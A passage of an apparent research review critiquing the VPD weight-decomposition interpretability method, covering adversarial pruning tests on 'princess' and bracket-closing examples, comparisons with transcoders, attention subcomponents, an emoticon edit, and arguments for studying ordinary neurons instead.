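| Random only | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry a signal for femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", so the explanation applies to more than the original sentence.

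According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six are enough to produce "her" but not to suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else, so they aren't the whole computation. Random masks didn't reveal this, and gave "her" a higher probability than the importances alone did. Pruning with random masks also failed, so the problem isn't limited to methods that use the importances as masks.

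The other case was closing an angle bracket. In a text that opens a bracket and continues "u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Pruning with the adversary left 158 subcomponents, while pruning with the importances as masks left 14. (The model also considers closing the bracket straight after "u", with a probability of 0.119, and the adversarially pruned graph for that prediction has 162.)

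In this example, when the researchers removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the target model, the probability of a closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part graph, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 when the importances served as masks. Someone relying on the importance masks would have wrongly concluded that the model's prediction didn't depend on this attention layer.

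I think this is the strongest evidence in the paper for adversarial masks, because the check doesn't depend on accepting VPD's definition of importance. But it covers only one prediction, and the larger graphs aren't necessarily the right size. Some of their 150 or so parts may be there only to limit interference. The "princess" graph still loses some accuracy under the adversary, so it may also be missing some parts.

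The comparison for "princess" isn't quite even either, because the penalty on importances was 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one. The bracket comparison is fairer, with penalties of 0.1 and 0.05, and its graphs still differed elevenfold in size. High confidence in the right token doesn't distinguish good graphs from bad ones. Bushnaq and colleagues take it as a bad sign that small graphs often predict the right token more confidently than the target model does, but their adversarially pruned graph for "her" does the same, with a probability of 1.000 when its importances serve as masks.

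### Does VPD beat transcoders?

To compare VPD with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of the target model at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. Active parts are hard to count fairly because a VPD subcomponent covers one matrix while a transcoder latent covers a whole MLP, so they counted in three ways.

When each method used its standard training objective, VPD had a smaller rise in loss for a given number of active parts, and this held for all three counts. But the comparison clearly favors VPD, because the test measures how well a method reproduces the model's final predictions. VPD learns to do this, while standard transcoders learn to copy each layer's activations.

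The researchers therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions too. They used two main setups. In one, each transcoder receives clean activations from the original model. In the other, it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Here are the increases in loss for ordinary transcoders and for VPD:

| Method | Tested on clean activations | Tested with accumulated errors |
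|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its lead when the objectives match, and the best transcoders clearly outperform it on clean activations. But VPD's loss is about the same in both tests, while the transcoders' losses rise sharply in the setup they weren't trained for. Transcoders trained with accumulated errors evidently learn both to imitate the MLPs and to compensate for those errors. VPD is less able to compensate because its parts must sum to the original weights.

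This counts in VPD's favor, but the two methods were trained differently. VPD's training masks random subsets of matrices, so it covers situations like both tests, whereas each transcoder trained in only one. Transcoders trained on a mixture might be stable too, but the experiment didn't test this. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 texts with 512 tokens each), while the transcoders trained on 500 million.

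VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder latents, and better than latents trained on the final predictions, on a readability test in which a language model had to spot the odd one out among text examples. VPD scored much worse unless importances below 0.1 were ignored. It also scored poorly on a similar test by Cao and colleagues, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

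### Attention and editing

Transcoders replace MLPs, so they don't explain how attention heads select which tokens to attend to. VPD decomposes the attention matrices like any other weight matrices, and its subcomponents usually span several heads. Nonzero weights in several heads are weak evidence that the heads work together, but Bushnaq and colleagues also tested this directly for a pair of query and key subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores destroyed attention to the recent past in every head that had shown much of it. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head", but in this model one pair of subcomponents produces it across several heads.

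The researchers also edited one of the subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, changing its output by hand to strongly promote the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in the rest of the text. The researchers call the example cherry-picked. They chose it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The result is encouraging because it shows that a person can use a subcomponent's apparent meaning to make a predictable change, but it doesn't show that VPD is a better way to edit models than fine-tuning.

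### The case for ordinary neurons

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, which also published VPD, and in the Anthropic Fellows Program questioned whether anyone needs to learn a decomposition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions of neurons in a related model that let a judge predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. They argue for studying a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.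 If this view is right, much of VPD's work on MLPs may be unnecessary. Each neuron already corresponds to a rank-one piece of the input matrix and another of the output matrix, and these pieces sum exactly to the weights without any training. Learning a decomposition would then be useful mostly for attention, where neurons offer no ready-made way to split the matrices, and for any MLP computations that individual neurons don't separate well. The neuron results also don't show that unneeded neurons can be removed in any combination. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest activations all at once, the kind of test that gave misleadingly small graphs for "princess" and the angle bracket. Researchers could settle much of this by treating neurons as the subcomponents, training only the predictor, and running VPD's adversary on the result. If neurons needed about as few active parts as VPD's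 subcomponents and withstood the adversary as well, there would be little reason to learn new pieces for the MLPs.
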